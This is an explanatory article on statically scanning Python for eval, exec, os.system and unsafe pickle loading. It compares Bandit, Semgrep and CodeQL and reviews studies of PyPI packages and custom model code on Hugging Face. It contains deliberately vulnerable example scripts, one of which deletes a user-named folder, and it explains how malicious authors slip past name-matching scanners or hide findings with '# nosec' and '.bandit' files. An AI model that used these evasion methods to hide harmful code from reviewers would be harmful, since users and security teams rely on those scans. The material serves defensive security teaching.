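# Static Screening of Python Code for eval, exec, os.system and Unsafe Deserialisation

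## What eval, exec, os.system and pickle do, and how tools look for them

Static screening means examining code or a saved file for signs of danger without running it. The simplest screening tools for Python compare what they read with a pattern list, which is a set of names or code shapes. These lists commonly include the functions eval, exec and os.system, and the functions that load pickles (Python's built-in format for saved objects). Each of these functions can carry out instructions contained in text or stored bytes, including instructions to delete files.

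Each also has legitimate uses, so a scanner may flag harmless code. It may also miss dangerous code, because a program can carry out the same actions without any of these names appearing openly in its source. How often each error occurs depends on the tool and on who wrote the code and why, and this determines how far a warning or a clean scan can be trusted.

### How text becomes action

A Python program normally keeps its instructions separate from its data. The programmer writes the instructions in advance. Data such as names, numbers and messages arrives later, and the program stores or prints it. If a user types `x+1` into a form, the program receives a three-character string and does not run it as code.

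The function eval removes that separation. It takes a string, evaluates it as a Python expression and returns the result. In an example from *Built-in functions*, part of Python's official reference, x is 1 and `eval('x+1')` returns 2. An expression can also contain function calls, so the string can do much more than arithmetic. The function exec runs whole statements from a string, such as assignments, loops and imports. For example, `exec("y = 2 + 3")` creates a variable y with the value 5.

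Python's documentation for `eval` and `exec` now has a warning that they execute arbitrary code and that calling them with untrusted input leads to vulnerabilities. In May 2024, the developer DanielRuf (2024) complained in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf* that the documentation had no such warning, and cited a blog post about code injection vulnerabilities that generative AI had caused.

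`os.system` passes its string to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so `os.system("echo hello")` prints hello. On Linux or macOS, a semicolon separates two shell commands, so `os.system("echo hello; date")` prints hello and then today's date. Python's *os* reference page recommends using the newer subprocess module instead. The call `subprocess.run(["echo", "hello; date"])` starts the echo program directly, without a shell, and passes it one argument, so the output is the literal text `hello; date`.

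Adding `shell=True` to a subprocess call runs the command through a shell. According to Python's subprocess documentation, the application is then responsible for quoting every special character. The documentation also warns that Windows may launch batch files in a shell regardless of the options the programmer chose, so a search for `shell=True` would miss those cases.

Pickle is the least obvious of the four, because loading a pickle seems only to read data. Pickling converts Python objects into a stream of bytes, and loading, or deserialisation, converts the bytes back into objects. According to Python's *pickle*, the stream contains the names of functions and classes, not their code. When Python loads the stream, it imports the module each name belongs to and fetches the object with that name.

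Take a pickle of the date 1 May 2026. It holds the name of the class `datetime.date` and a few bytes for the year, month and day. When a program runs `pickle.loads(data)`, Python imports the datetime module, finds the class and calls it with those bytes. Nothing in the loading program mentions dates. The contents of the file determined what Python imported and called, and a different file could name a function that starts another program. (The file format is a small instruction set, which matters a great deal to anyone who tries to scan it.)

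Python's documentation therefore advises unpickling only trusted data and suggests JSON, a text format, for anything else. By default, JSON can represent only some basic built-in types and no custom classes, and loading an untrusted JSON file does not in itself let anyone run code. *CWE-502*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), goes a little further and advises programmers to use pickle only where their design allows no text-based alternative.

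### Whose privileges the action has

In all four cases, the action has the privileges of the process that made the call. If a researcher runs a script on a laptop, a string that reaches eval can read and delete whatever the researcher's account can. OpenMV's *Dynamic code*, a manual for programmable cameras, states that input passed to eval or exec can do anything the calling script could do. A program started by subprocess also inherits its parent's environment variables by default, and developers often keep passwords and access keys there. On Linux and similar systems, Python can start the new program under another user's account, but only if the programmer specifies one.

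Code injection is serious because it makes a program run an outsider's text as code, with the program's own privileges. The American non-profit MITRE describes it in *CWE-94*, an entry in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. One example there is a short script that asks for a comma-separated list of numbers and passes the reply to eval. The script is meant to sum the numbers, but it also executes any Python expression the user types, which can give the user access to resources they can't reach directly. An easy fix here is to split the reply at the commas and convert each piece to an integer, so that anything else produces an error.

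MITRE has separate entries for shell commands and unsafe deserialisation, though the mechanism is similar. The entry on shell commands, which the University of Bamberg's *CWE 78* reproduces, describes a program that looks up the address of a host named by the user. An attacker cannot stop the lookup from running, but if the program does not remove command separators from the name, the attacker can add a second command to run after the lookup.

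### Where AI systems meet such code

Some applications run Python code written by a language model straight away. MITRE's catalogue of real flaws includes a mathematics component in a language-model framework that translated the user's input into a Python expression and passed it to exec. In another case, a library built a prompt around the user's input, asked a model for code and executed the answer. A request in ordinary language can be enough to attack such an application, because the model writes the code.

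AI coding agents also read repositories, including ones by strangers, and may run the tests and build scripts in them. The files may already contain a dangerous call before the agent writes any code.

The third meeting point is model loading. Developers download trained models from public hubs, and a download may include a pickle, Python source files, or both. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with a new kind of component needs source code that describes how to apply its weights. Without that code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. If the user sets an option such as `trust_remote_code=True`, the loading library runs the downloaded source files with the same privileges as any other local Python process. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosted about 2.1 million models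 in January 2026, far too many for people to review one by one. Pickles add to the exposure, and MITRE's entry on unsafe deserialisation, *CWE-502*, rates the weakness "often prevalent" for AI and machine-learning products.

Finally, users install agent skills, which are folders of instructions and optional scripts that an AI agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in a certain kind of form. Installing a skill is like installing a small program from its publisher, except that part of it is written instructions for the agent.

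### Finding dangerous code, and containing it

Static analysis examines code or a file without running it. The simplest kind looks for names. Bandit, a Python scanner which Pozo Ramos describes in *Bandit*, parses each file into a syntax tree (a structure with a node for each call, name and value) and runs its checks on that. Data-flow analysis traces whether a value from an untrusted source, such as a web request, can reach a dangerous call. MITRE's entry on code injection rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis as high, while noting that it finds "some instances". The entry gives no error rates, so users can't judge from the rating how much to trust any particular tool.

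A denylist is a list of what a tool forbids or flags. Everything else passes, including any threat that nobody thought to list. MITRE warns that a denylist used to check user input will probably miss at least one malicious input, especially if the code's environment changes. A list of function names has the same weakness, since new versions of Python and new libraries bring new functions. MITRE still considers denylists useful for detecting possible attacks.

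An allowlist names what the tool permits, and the tool refuses or flags everything else, so an omission from the list inconveniences the user but does not create a vulnerability. But the list has to check the right property. MITRE points out that a rule allowing only letters and digits can still admit a dangerous function, because the function's name may consist entirely of letters. For deserialisation, MITRE recommends an allowlist of acceptable classes but says this alone is not sufficient, because researchers keep finding new ways to misuse classes that looked harmless.

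Other protections are designed for cases where dangerous code does run. A sandbox separates running code from the rest of the machine, for instance by confining it to one part of the file system. MITRE cautions that this may only limit the damage to the operating system, and that the attacker may still have access to the rest of the application and its data.

Capability restriction means giving code only the functions, files and connections that it needs. A pickle loader can apply it by overriding the method that looks up names so that it returns a few approved classes and refuses everything else. Restricting eval is much harder. Giving it a reduced set of built-in functions "is not a security mechanism", according to Python's documentation, because the executed code can still reach all the built-in functions.

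### Vulnerable code and malicious code

People use scanners to look for both vulnerable code and malicious code, which are easy to confuse. Code is vulnerable if an honest author has left an opening through which hostile input could do harm, and malicious if the author intends the harm.

*Deserialization of user-controlled data*, a page in the documentation of the data-flow analyser CodeQL, shows a vulnerable web application that takes part of the address a visitor requests and passes it to `pickle.loads`. The programmer had no reason to disguise the call, so it appears under its usual name and a pattern list can find it. But the same list would also flag the many `pickle.loads` calls that only receive files written by the same program. Siddiq and colleagues call this kind of pattern a "security smell", which may point to a vulnerability but is not always one.

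A malicious author, by contrast, knows that scanners exist and can write code that avoids the names on the list. Python makes this fairly easy, since a program can call the same function in several ways and can look up a function by a name it builds while running. Siddiq and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a model with harmful code, and also one who hijacks a respected maintainer's account, which makes the author's reputation a poor guide to whether the code is safe.

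Data-flow analysis can miss malicious code because it looks for a path from an outsider's input to a dangerous call, and malicious code needs no outside input. For example, a file that passes a fixed, destructive command to os.system has no injection flaw, because the file's author supplied the command. An analyser that reports only injection would correctly pass this file, so users can't take a pass to mean that a file is safe.

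How well a tool finds honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds deliberate attacks, and vice versa. For example, a signature that matches known attacks may not detect careless code.

### Measuring a scanner's errors

Suppose that a company scans 1,000 files, of which 50 are in fact dangerous. The numbers are invented.

| | Scanner flags | Scanner passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
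| Dangerous files | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless files | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All files | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous items that the scanner flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share that it misses, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

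Although the false-positive rate in this example is only 10%, about seven warnings in ten are false, so precision is about 30%. This is because harmless files outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. Precision falls further as dangerous files become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 files were dangerous, the same scanner, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would flag 8 of them along with 99 harmless ones, for a precision of about 7%. Precision measured on a test set that is half malware is therefore a poor guide to the precision a company would get on its own files.

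Of the 865 files that passed the scan, 10 are dangerous. That is about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all files before the scan, so a file that passed is roughly three quarters less likely to be dangerous.

These figures all depend on what the tester counts as dangerous. A warning about `eval('x+1')` is correct if the aim is to find every use of eval, but a false positive if the aim is to find code that an outsider could exploit. Two studies of the same tool can report very different precision for this reason alone.

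The 80% recall was measured on the test files. An attacker who can obtain the scanner can run it on a malicious file and keep rewriting the code until the warning disappears. The measured recall is then a poor guide to whether the scanner will flag that file.

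## Bandit: matching function names in a source file

Bandit is a free scanner that reads Python source files and reports calls and settings that often lead to security problems. Hewlett-Packard and others first developed it for OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, and the Python Code Quality Authority now maintains it. The current release, 1.9.4, dates from February 2026. Bandit's method is simple enough to follow by hand. Several other tools have adapted its rules, so they share its strengths and gaps.

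### From source file to warning

Bandit begins by parsing. It passes the text of each file to `ast`, a module in Python's standard library, which builds the syntax tree without running anything. Take the line `os.system("ls " + folder)`, which lists the contents of a folder. Its tree looks roughly like this:

```
Call
  function: Attribute
    value: Name "os"
    attribute: "system"
  argument: BinOp (+)
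    left: Constant "ls "
    right: Name "folder"
```

Working from the syntax tree makes Bandit more accurate than a text search. A search for `eval(` would also match comments, quoted strings and the harmless function `ast.literal_eval`. The tree leaves out comments, stores quoted strings as constants, and records `literal_eval` as a different name from `eval`.

Bandit then visits the nodes of the tree, starting at the top. Each rule applies to certain kinds of node, such as calls, imports or strings. When Bandit reaches a call, it runs all the rules for calls.

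Most of these rules need the function's full name, which programmers often shorten. Bandit's *node_visitor.py*, the file that controls the visit, therefore keeps a table of abbreviations. After `import pandas as pd`, the table records that `pd` stands for `pandas`. After `from os import system`, it records that `system` stands for `os.system`. When Bandit reaches the call `pd.read_pickle(...)`, it looks up `pd` and works out the full name, `pandas.read_pickle`.

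Only import statements add entries to this table, so Bandit reports some harmless calls and misses some dangerous ones. If a programmer imports `system` from `os` and then defines a function, also called `system`, that prints a greeting, Bandit still reads every later call to `system` as `os.system` and reports it. A developer describes this situation in a code comment and adds, "We need better tracking of names." Bandit also gets an empty name for calls that have no plain name to look up, such as a call to the first item in a list of functions. According to a comment in an early version of the lookup code, kept on the hosting site OpenDev, the result "will not tell you what the name actually refers to".

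For the simplest rules, the code in Bandit's *blacklisting.py* then compares the called function's name with lists of names and reports any match. An entry can include a wildcard, so `telnetlib.*` covers every function in an old module for remote logins. Other rules, including the ones for shell commands, have their own code and also examine the call's arguments.

Bandit rates each finding's severity and confidence as Low, Medium or High, and prints both ratings with the rule's number, the file and the line. For the simple list rules, the severity comes from the list and the confidence is always High. High confidence here means little more than that the name matched, because Bandit has not checked whether the call is dangerous in context.

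### The rules for exec, eval, pickle and the shell

Rule B102 reports every use of `exec` with Medium severity and High confidence, as the sample report in Bandit's *B102* shows. Rule B307 does the same for `eval`. Bandit's *blacklist_calls*, the current documentation of the list rules, contains a single entry for B307, whose message suggests `ast.literal_eval` as a safer replacement.

Rule B301 covers pickle loading and has twelve entries, all with Medium severity. Besides `pickle.load` and `pickle.loads`, they include functions from dill (an extended version of pickle), shelve (which keeps pickled objects in a file on disk) and the data-analysis library pandas.

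These three rules don't check the argument, so Bandit gives the same warning for `eval("2 + 3")` as for calling `eval` on a message from a stranger.

The two main shell rules look at the argument, though not very closely. B602 covers subprocess calls with `shell=True`, and B605 covers functions that always use a shell, such as `os.system` and `os.popen`. According to Bandit's *B602*, the severity is Low for a fixed string without special characters, Medium for a fixed string with wildcards or similar characters, and High for a string the program builds.

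The code is cruder than this description, at least in release 1.7.2, where Bandit assigns Low if the argument is a quoted string and High otherwise. B605 works the same way in that release, although its documentation page, Bandit's *B605*, describes the warning simply as Low.

Bandit rates `os.system("ls")` as Low severity. If the programmer stores `"ls"` in a variable and passes the variable instead, the severity rises to High, although the command is identical. Bandit doesn't check the line that set the variable. In *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021) describe this as a general limit of the tool, which parses statements, functions and parameters without considering the flow between them.

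Bandit's term "severity" is a little misleading. For B602, the levels reflect how likely the code is to be open to injection, according to the rule's documentation, not how much damage an attack would do. A High from B602 and a Medium from B301 are therefore not really on the same scale, since a successful attack through either could run arbitrary commands.

### One script, line by line

The following script is only for reading, because its last line deletes a folder. In this example, strangers can type the answers to its prompts, as they could at a public terminal.

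```python
 1  import ast
 2  import os
 3  import shutil
 4  import subprocess
 5  import pandas as pd
 6  from helpers import calculate
 7
 8  total = eval("2 + 3")
 9  sizes = ast.literal_eval(input("List of sizes: "))
10  folder = input("Folder: ")
11  os.system("ls " + folder)
12  subprocess.run(["date"])
13  table = pd.read_pickle("results.pkl")
14  answer = calculate(input("Sum: "))
15  evaluate = eval
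16  answer = evaluate(input("Sum: "))
17  shutil.rmtree(folder)
```

The function on line 6 comes from a second file, `helpers.py`:

```python
def calculate(text):
    return eval(text)
```

These are the results that Bandit's rules give for the main script:

| Line | Bandit's warning | Could a stranger do harm here? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, import of subprocess | B404, Low | No |
| 8, eval on a constant | B307, Medium | No |
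| 9, `ast.literal_eval` | None | No |
| 11, `os.system` on a joined string | B605, High | Yes |
| 12, subprocess with a fixed list | B603 and B607, both Low | Very unlikely |
| 13, `pd.read_pickle` | B301, Medium | Only by supplying or changing the file |
| 14, helper from another file | None | Yes |
| 16, eval through a variable | None | Yes |
| 17, deletion of a folder | None | Yes |

The string on line 8 is fixed, so the result is always 5, and the warning is a false positive for a team looking for exploitable code. The scanner Semgrep doesn't give this warning because its *eval-detected* rule, which cites B307 as its source, excludes calls on a constant string.

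Bandit correctly leaves line 9 unflagged, because `ast.literal_eval` accepts only literals, such as numbers, strings and lists. It raises an error for anything else, including a function call typed by a stranger.

Line 11 is the clearest success, because a stranger can add a second command after a semicolon. The High severity is deserved, although Bandit would also have assigned it if line 10 had been `folder = "reports"`.

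Line 12 prints the date without using a shell or any text from the user, yet it produces two warnings, B603 and B607. B603 applies to any subprocess call without a shell, although Bandit's *B603* states that such calls are not vulnerable to shell injection. B607 applies because `date` isn't a full path. The operating system searches a list of folders for the program, so an attacker who could change that list could substitute a different program, but someone with that much access could probably do harm more directly. The import on line 4 produces a third warning, and all three are rated Low.

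Whether the warning on line 13 is right depends on who could have written to `results.pkl`. The script doesn't show this, so a person has to find out.

On line 14, Bandit resolves the name to `helpers.calculate`, which is on none of its lists, so it doesn't flag the line, even though the stranger's text goes straight to eval. If the team scans `helpers.py` too, Bandit reports the eval there, with the same Medium severity and High confidence as the harmless eval on line 8. The warning doesn't include line 14, so the reviewer has to find each call to `calculate` and check its arguments.

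Line 16 has the same vulnerability, but Bandit reports nothing. Line 15 gives `eval` a second name, `evaluate`. Because this is an assignment rather than an import, Bandit doesn't add the name to its table of abbreviations. It then compares `evaluate` with its lists and finds no match.

Line 17 deletes the folder that the stranger named on line 10, along with everything in it. Bandit has no rule for deleting files or folders.

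If the pickle file is trustworthy, four lines of the script are dangerous (11, 14, 16 and 17), and Bandit flags one of them. Its misses have different causes, which call for different remedies. The script was written to expose gaps, so this result is not an estimate of Bandit's recall on ordinary code.

### Four kinds of miss

**The listed name never appears at the call**, as on line 16. The Ruff code checker has a rule that goes further than Bandit. According to the rule's documentation, Astral's *suspicious-eval-usage (S307)*, a preview version flags any reference to eval, not just calls to it. That would catch line 15, but not a program that looks up eval by a name it builds while running, because the source code then contains no reference to match.

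**A library makes the call internally.** Bandit missed line 13 for this reason until a few years ago. A contributor pointed out to its developers that `pandas.read_pickle` uses `pickle.load` "under the hood" and proposed adding `read_pickle` to the list. Bandit doesn't scan the code of pandas when it scans a script that uses pandas, so it also misses any other library function that unpickles data until somebody adds that function's name. One example is a receiving function in the messaging library ZeroMQ, which several AI model servers have used. A team could scan all its libraries too, but it would get a very large number of warnings about other people's code, with no indication of which ones its own program can trigger.

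On line 14, the untrusted text enters in one file and reaches `eval` in another. Each file looks unremarkable alone, and a programmer who reviews only `helpers.py` might reasonably assume that `calculate` receives trusted formulas. Bandit cannot follow a value from one file to the next, as a data-flow analyser such as CodeQL can, and a longer list of names would not change that.

A program can do harm without calling any function on Bandit's lists. Line 17 is one example, and a program could also overwrite a document or send a private file to a website. If Bandit added `shutil.rmtree` to a list, it would also flag programs that use it to delete their own temporary files. Name matching works fairly well for `eval` and `exec` because few functions turn text into code and most programs don't need them. Deleting, writing and sending data are normal in software, so the names of functions that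 do these things are much weaker evidence of danger.

An honest programmer can accidentally write code that falls into any of these four gaps. The last gap is the most convenient for malicious programmers because they don't have to disguise the code.

In 2017 a user showed that Bandit missed modules imported through `importlib`, Python's library for importing modules by name. Launchpad's *Check imports created from importlib* records the problem as fixed, but the current code can match a module's name only if it is written in the call itself, not if the program computes it.

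### Why no list can settle the matter

Better tracking and longer lists would remove many of these misses. However, a result in the theory of computation shows that no tool can report exactly those calls to eval that can receive an outsider's text.

According to Rice's theorem (1953), if a question about what programs do when they run has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. "Can a user's text reach eval?" is such a question. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written, such as "Does this file contain a call to something named eval?" Bandit can always answer that question, and it uses the answer as a substitute for what people want to know, which is whether a user's text can reach eval.

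A short program shows why the harder question has no general solution:

```python
simulate(other_program)
eval(input("Sum: "))
```

Here `simulate` is a function that steps through another program, without access to the user or to files, and returns when that program finishes. Python reaches the second line, which passes the user's text to eval, only if `simulate` returns, so the eval is harmless if the other program runs forever.

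Anyone with a perfect checker for this question could apply it to these two lines to find out whether any program they chose would ever finish. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist. For example, the other program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop when it finds one. To decide whether the eval is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

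A tool that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs. It can lean towards flagging and report some harmless code, or lean towards passing and miss some dangerous code. Bandit makes both kinds of error in the script above, on lines 8 and 16. A tool can avoid these errors by returning "don't know", or by using a form of allowlist that accepts only programs simple enough to check.

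The theorem implies that every tool makes errors, but it doesn't establish how common they are. A tool could be right about every program written for an honest purpose and fail only on strange ones. Bandit gets lines 8, 14 and 16 of the script above wrong because it doesn't try to follow values, a design choice that keeps the tool simple. A data-flow analyser could in principle get them right. The theorem matters more when a program's author is hostile, because a hostile author can choose to write one of the strange programs.

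### Auditors and automatic gates

Scanners inevitably make errors, so their developers have to decide which kind to prefer. Kevin London, a software engineer, raised this issue in an interview with Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure. He scanned 16 popular open-source projects with Bandit and found potential problems in 11. Security professionals had told him that Bandit produced too many irrelevant warnings on real projects, and that they didn't yet feel able to give it to developers.

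Travis McPeak, a security architect who worked on Bandit at Hewlett-Packard, replied that different users tolerate different errors. A penetration tester, who looks for ways into a system, can skim past obvious false positives in seconds but doesn't want to lose a good lead. An automatic gate blocks a code change until the warnings are gone, so each false positive stops somebody's work and the team needs to be sure about every issue. For gates, McPeak suggested reporting only findings with at least Medium severity and at least Medium confidence.

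On the example script, that filter removes the three Low warnings from lines 4 and 12. Of the remaining warnings, on lines 8, 11 and 13, one is clearly right, one is false and one depends on the file. This improves precision, but the reply only addresses the complaint about noise. A filter can only remove warnings, so even a penetration tester who turns every filter off gets no warnings for lines 14, 16 and 17.

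Teams can also switch off whole rules. One project on OpenDev skips B404, B603 and B607, the three rules behind the Low warnings above, with the comment that the project often uses subprocesses and requires "a lot of trust" in how it does so. It also skips the rule about weak random numbers because it very rarely needs secure ones. These choices are sensible for people who know their own code, but they mean that two projects that both "passed Bandit" may have been checked for quite different things.

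For single lines, Bandit offers the comment `# nosec`. A developer who has reviewed line 8 and considers it harmless could write:

```python
total = eval("2 + 3")  # nosec B307
```

Bandit then no longer reports B307 for this line. Without a rule number, the comment silences every rule. Bandit's *Configuration* recommends naming the rules, because a bare `# nosec` could also hide a different vulnerability added to the line later. If a node starts on a line with a bare comment, Bandit's code skips the node and everything inside it, so a bare comment on the first line of a function exempts the whole function.

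All of this assumes that the person running the scan can trust whoever wrote the comments. That is true within a company but not for a stranger's repository, whose owner can also write `# nosec`. The owner can also include a `.bandit` settings file that lists rules to skip, and Bandit looks for this file when it scans a folder recursively. Anyone who scans untrusted code should therefore check for a `.bandit` file first and run Bandit with `--ignore-nosec`, which disregards the comments.

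### The 2021 scan of PyPI

In the largest published use of Bandit, now several years old, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell scanned the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which most Python programmers install libraries. They started with the latest release of each of the 224,651 packages then listed and excluded those that were no longer available, came in unusual archive formats, worked only with the outdated Python 2.7 or contained nothing for Bandit to scan. This left 197,726 packages. They used every Bandit rule except one, about assertions, which had produced many false positives in early tests.

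Bandit reported 749,864 issues, or almost four per package. About 46% of the packages had at least one issue. Those packages had a median of three, and a quarter of them had seven or more. Most issues had Low severity, and Medium and High together made up about 41%. The most common types were risky error handling and possible code injection, and many of the possible injections involved the subprocess module.

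Ruohonen and colleagues did not verify any of the issues, as they acknowledge, so the 46% figure is not the share of Python packages that are vulnerable. Bandit reports an issue whenever a package imports pickle or subprocess, however the package uses them. The researchers also scanned test code, which users of a package may never run. The package with the most issues, PyGGI, had 2,589, all for catching an error and doing nothing about it, which is often poor style but much less serious than letting a stranger run commands.

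A high issue count may also mean only that a package is large. In the study's statistical model, a package with twice as many files has about 80% more issues on average, although packages of the same size differ widely. The study also gives every package equal weight, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a library with millions of users.

Bandit's rules have also changed since the study, so a new scan of the same packages would give a different percentage. The version in the study had a rule for `input`, which is safe in Python 3 but in Python 2 evaluates whatever the user types. Bandit has since removed that check and added others.

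The study can't show how many dangerous packages Bandit missed, either. The 54% with no issues may include packages with any of the four kinds of miss, and the researchers had no independent list of vulnerable packages to compare with. They suggest that even if only a tiny share of the issues were real vulnerabilities, the number would be large, and write that 0.01% would be more than seven thousand. This is an arithmetic error, since 0.01% of the 749,864 issues is about 75 and 1% is about 7,500. The true share could be lower or much higher than either percentage, and estimating it would require checking a random sample of the warnings by hand.

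## Custom model code on Hugging Face, read by three analysers

Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL on another large set of Python files, those that developers publish with AI models. The three tools look for unsafe code in different ways, so the study gives some idea of how much a scan's results depend on the choice of scanner.

### Why a model may include code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produced. Running the model also requires code that does calculations with those weights. For common designs, that code is already in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models. The model's repository then only has to supply the weights and a settings file with details such as the number of layers.

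A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to publish its code along with the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* demonstrates this with an image classifier. The developer writes one Python class for the settings and another for the calculations, then uploads both files with the weights. The repository of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, also includes a Python file that defines its settings.

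To load a model that needs such files, the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, as in Hugging Face's example:

```python
model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d",
    trust_remote_code=True,
    revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292",
)
```

With `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads the model's Python files and imports them. Importing a file runs every statement at its top level, so the code can act with the user's privileges before the model processes any input. The setting doesn't check whether the code's author is trustworthy.

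The `revision` line names one exact version of the repository. Without it, the user gets the latest version, which may contain malicious lines added since the user last read the code. Hugging Face strongly recommends naming a version for this reason. Naming a version only protects against later changes, not against harmful code already in that version.

A safe format for the weights doesn't remove the risk. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers loads safetensors weights when they are available, and that format can't contain executable code. But the Python files are separate from the weights, and the library imports them whatever format the weights are in.

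Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but still advises users to review the code and its author. Many users don't seem to realise what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 developer discussions and found that many people wrongly assumed the setting only let the library load metadata.

### How Semgrep matches the shape of code

A Semgrep rule contains a pattern that looks like ordinary code with gaps. According to Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax*, three dots stand for any number of items, such as arguments. The pattern `subprocess.run(..., shell=True, ...)` therefore matches any call to `subprocess.run` that includes `shell=True`, wherever that argument appears.

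A name that starts with a dollar sign stands for code that the rule's author doesn't know in advance. If the same name occurs twice in a pattern, it must match the same code both times. For example, `$X = $Y` followed by `$X = $Z` finds two successive assignments to one variable, which is often a mistake because the second overwrites the first.

Like Bandit, Semgrep recognises functions that a program has imported under another name. It also tracks constants, so if a program sets `formula = "2 + 3"` and then calls `eval(formula)`, Semgrep treats the call as `eval` on a fixed string.

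Rules can combine several patterns to express conditions that a plain list of function names can't. Semgrep's *eval-detected* matches `eval(...)` unless the argument is a fixed string, as in `eval("...")`. *numpy-in-pytorch-modules*, from the security company Trail of Bits, reports calls to NumPy, a numerical library, only inside a class that defines part of a model in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

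### How CodeQL follows a value

CodeQL turns a program into a database of its functions, variables and how values can move between them. A query then searches this database. The query in GitHub's *Code injection* looks for user input, such as part of a web request, that reaches `eval` or `exec`. The place where untrusted data enters is called the source, and the dangerous call is called the sink.

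CodeQL can follow a visitor's text from a web request through a program that stores it in a variable, adds `"2 * "` in front and passes the result to a function in another file, which calls `eval`. If CodeQL finds a complete path from the source (the request) to the sink (the `eval` call), it reports the path so a reviewer can check every step.

CodeQL can also lose the path from source to sink when a Python program chooses which function to call at run time. Data-flow analysis reduces the reliance on lists, but it still needs descriptions of sources and sinks written in advance, so CodeQL will miss a request that arrives through a web framework nobody has described.

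### Where the methods agree and differ

The following web application has two functions that call `eval`:

```python
from flask import Flask, request
app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/day")
def seconds_per_day():
    formula = "24 * 60 * 60"
    return str(eval(formula))

@app.route("/sum")
def visitor_sum():
    formula = request.args["formula"]
    return str(eval(formula))
```

The function `seconds_per_day` always evaluates the same string, which visitors can't change. `visitor_sum` evaluates a string from the visitor's request, so anyone who can reach the page can run Python code on the server.

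All three tools flag `visitor_sum`. Bandit also flags `seconds_per_day`, because it doesn't check the argument to `eval`. Semgrep doesn't flag that function because the argument is a constant string, and CodeQL doesn't flag it because no untrusted data reaches the call.

Semgrep and CodeQL agree on both functions, but for different reasons, and a slightly different function separates them. The helper `calculate(text)` from the Bandit example passes its argument straight to `eval`. If a team scans the helper's file without the program that uses it, the results are as follows:

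| What `eval` receives | Bandit | Semgrep's *eval-detected* | CodeQL's code-injection query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| Text from a web request | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| A function's argument, from an unknown caller | Flags | Flags | Passes |

Semgrep flags the helper because its argument isn't a constant. CodeQL needs a source, and the file doesn't contain one. This case matters for custom model code, which mostly consists of functions for other programs to call.

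These results depend on the rules as much as on the tools. Semgrep can also check where a value comes from, and its *user-eval* rule flags `eval` only if it finds user data in the call. The rules' ratings differ too. Semgrep's *eval-detected* has Low confidence, while Bandit's B307 has High confidence on weaker evidence. GitHub labels the precision of the code-injection query "high" but gives no measured rate with the label.

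### From 45,000 repositories to 67,009 files

Siddiq and colleagues began with a published list of 15 popular model hubs. They kept the five that were open to the public, that provided data on all their models and that let models run custom code on loading. They counted the repositories that had a custom-code tag or contained a file with a name typical of custom code, such as `hubconf.py` or any Python file name beginning with `modeling_`. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted every repository.

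The reported total is around 45,000 repositories, although the figures for the five sites add up to 46,097. About four fifths are on Hugging Face, where they make up only 1.74% of all models. The practice has grown quickly, and developers created 4,898 such repositories on Hugging Face in April 2025.

Many of the 128,487 Python files in the repositories, such as old utilities, never run when a user loads the model. To exclude these, the researchers started from the files that the loading library imports first. They traced function calls from there with a program called JARVIS and kept only the files that loading could reach, which left 67,009 files, or 52%. The 2021 scan of PyPI had no such step, so this study comes closer to measuring the code that users run.

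The researchers acknowledge that JARVIS may fail to follow imports that a program chooses while running, in which case the filter would leave out files that do run. This is probably rare in non-malicious code, but a malicious author could write code that way on purpose so that the analysers never receive the file.

The next table shows the share of repositories with at least one finding.

| Site | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
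|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 75.00% | 12.50% | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 46.15% | 38.46% | None |

Of the three large sites, OpenCSG looks worst in Bandit's results, ModelScope in Semgrep's, and Hugging Face, narrowly, in CodeQL's. The table is therefore a poor basis for deciding which site is safest.

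The OpenMMLab results are an even clearer reason not to read these percentages as rates of insecurity. Bandit flagged 12 of its 16 repositories, although OpenMMLab is the only one of the five sites whose maintainers review every contribution. About 86% of those findings were assertions, which are very common in ordinary Python.

### Similar totals, different findings

On Hugging Face, the three percentages are fairly close. Bandit flagged 2,824 repositories, Semgrep 1,691 and CodeQL 1,894. A single rule dominates each tool's results, but the kind of rule differs between tools, so the similar percentages don't mean that the tools found roughly the same problems. The totals below are calculated from the study's counts and percentages.

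| Tool | Findings on Hugging Face | Most common rule | Its findings | All other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | About 95,100 | Use of an assertion | 74,298 (78%) | About 20,800 |
| Semgrep | About 4,600 | NumPy inside a PyTorch module | 1,946 (42%) | About 2,700 |
| CodeQL | About 34,700 | Timing attack against a secret | 34,132 (98%) | About 530 |

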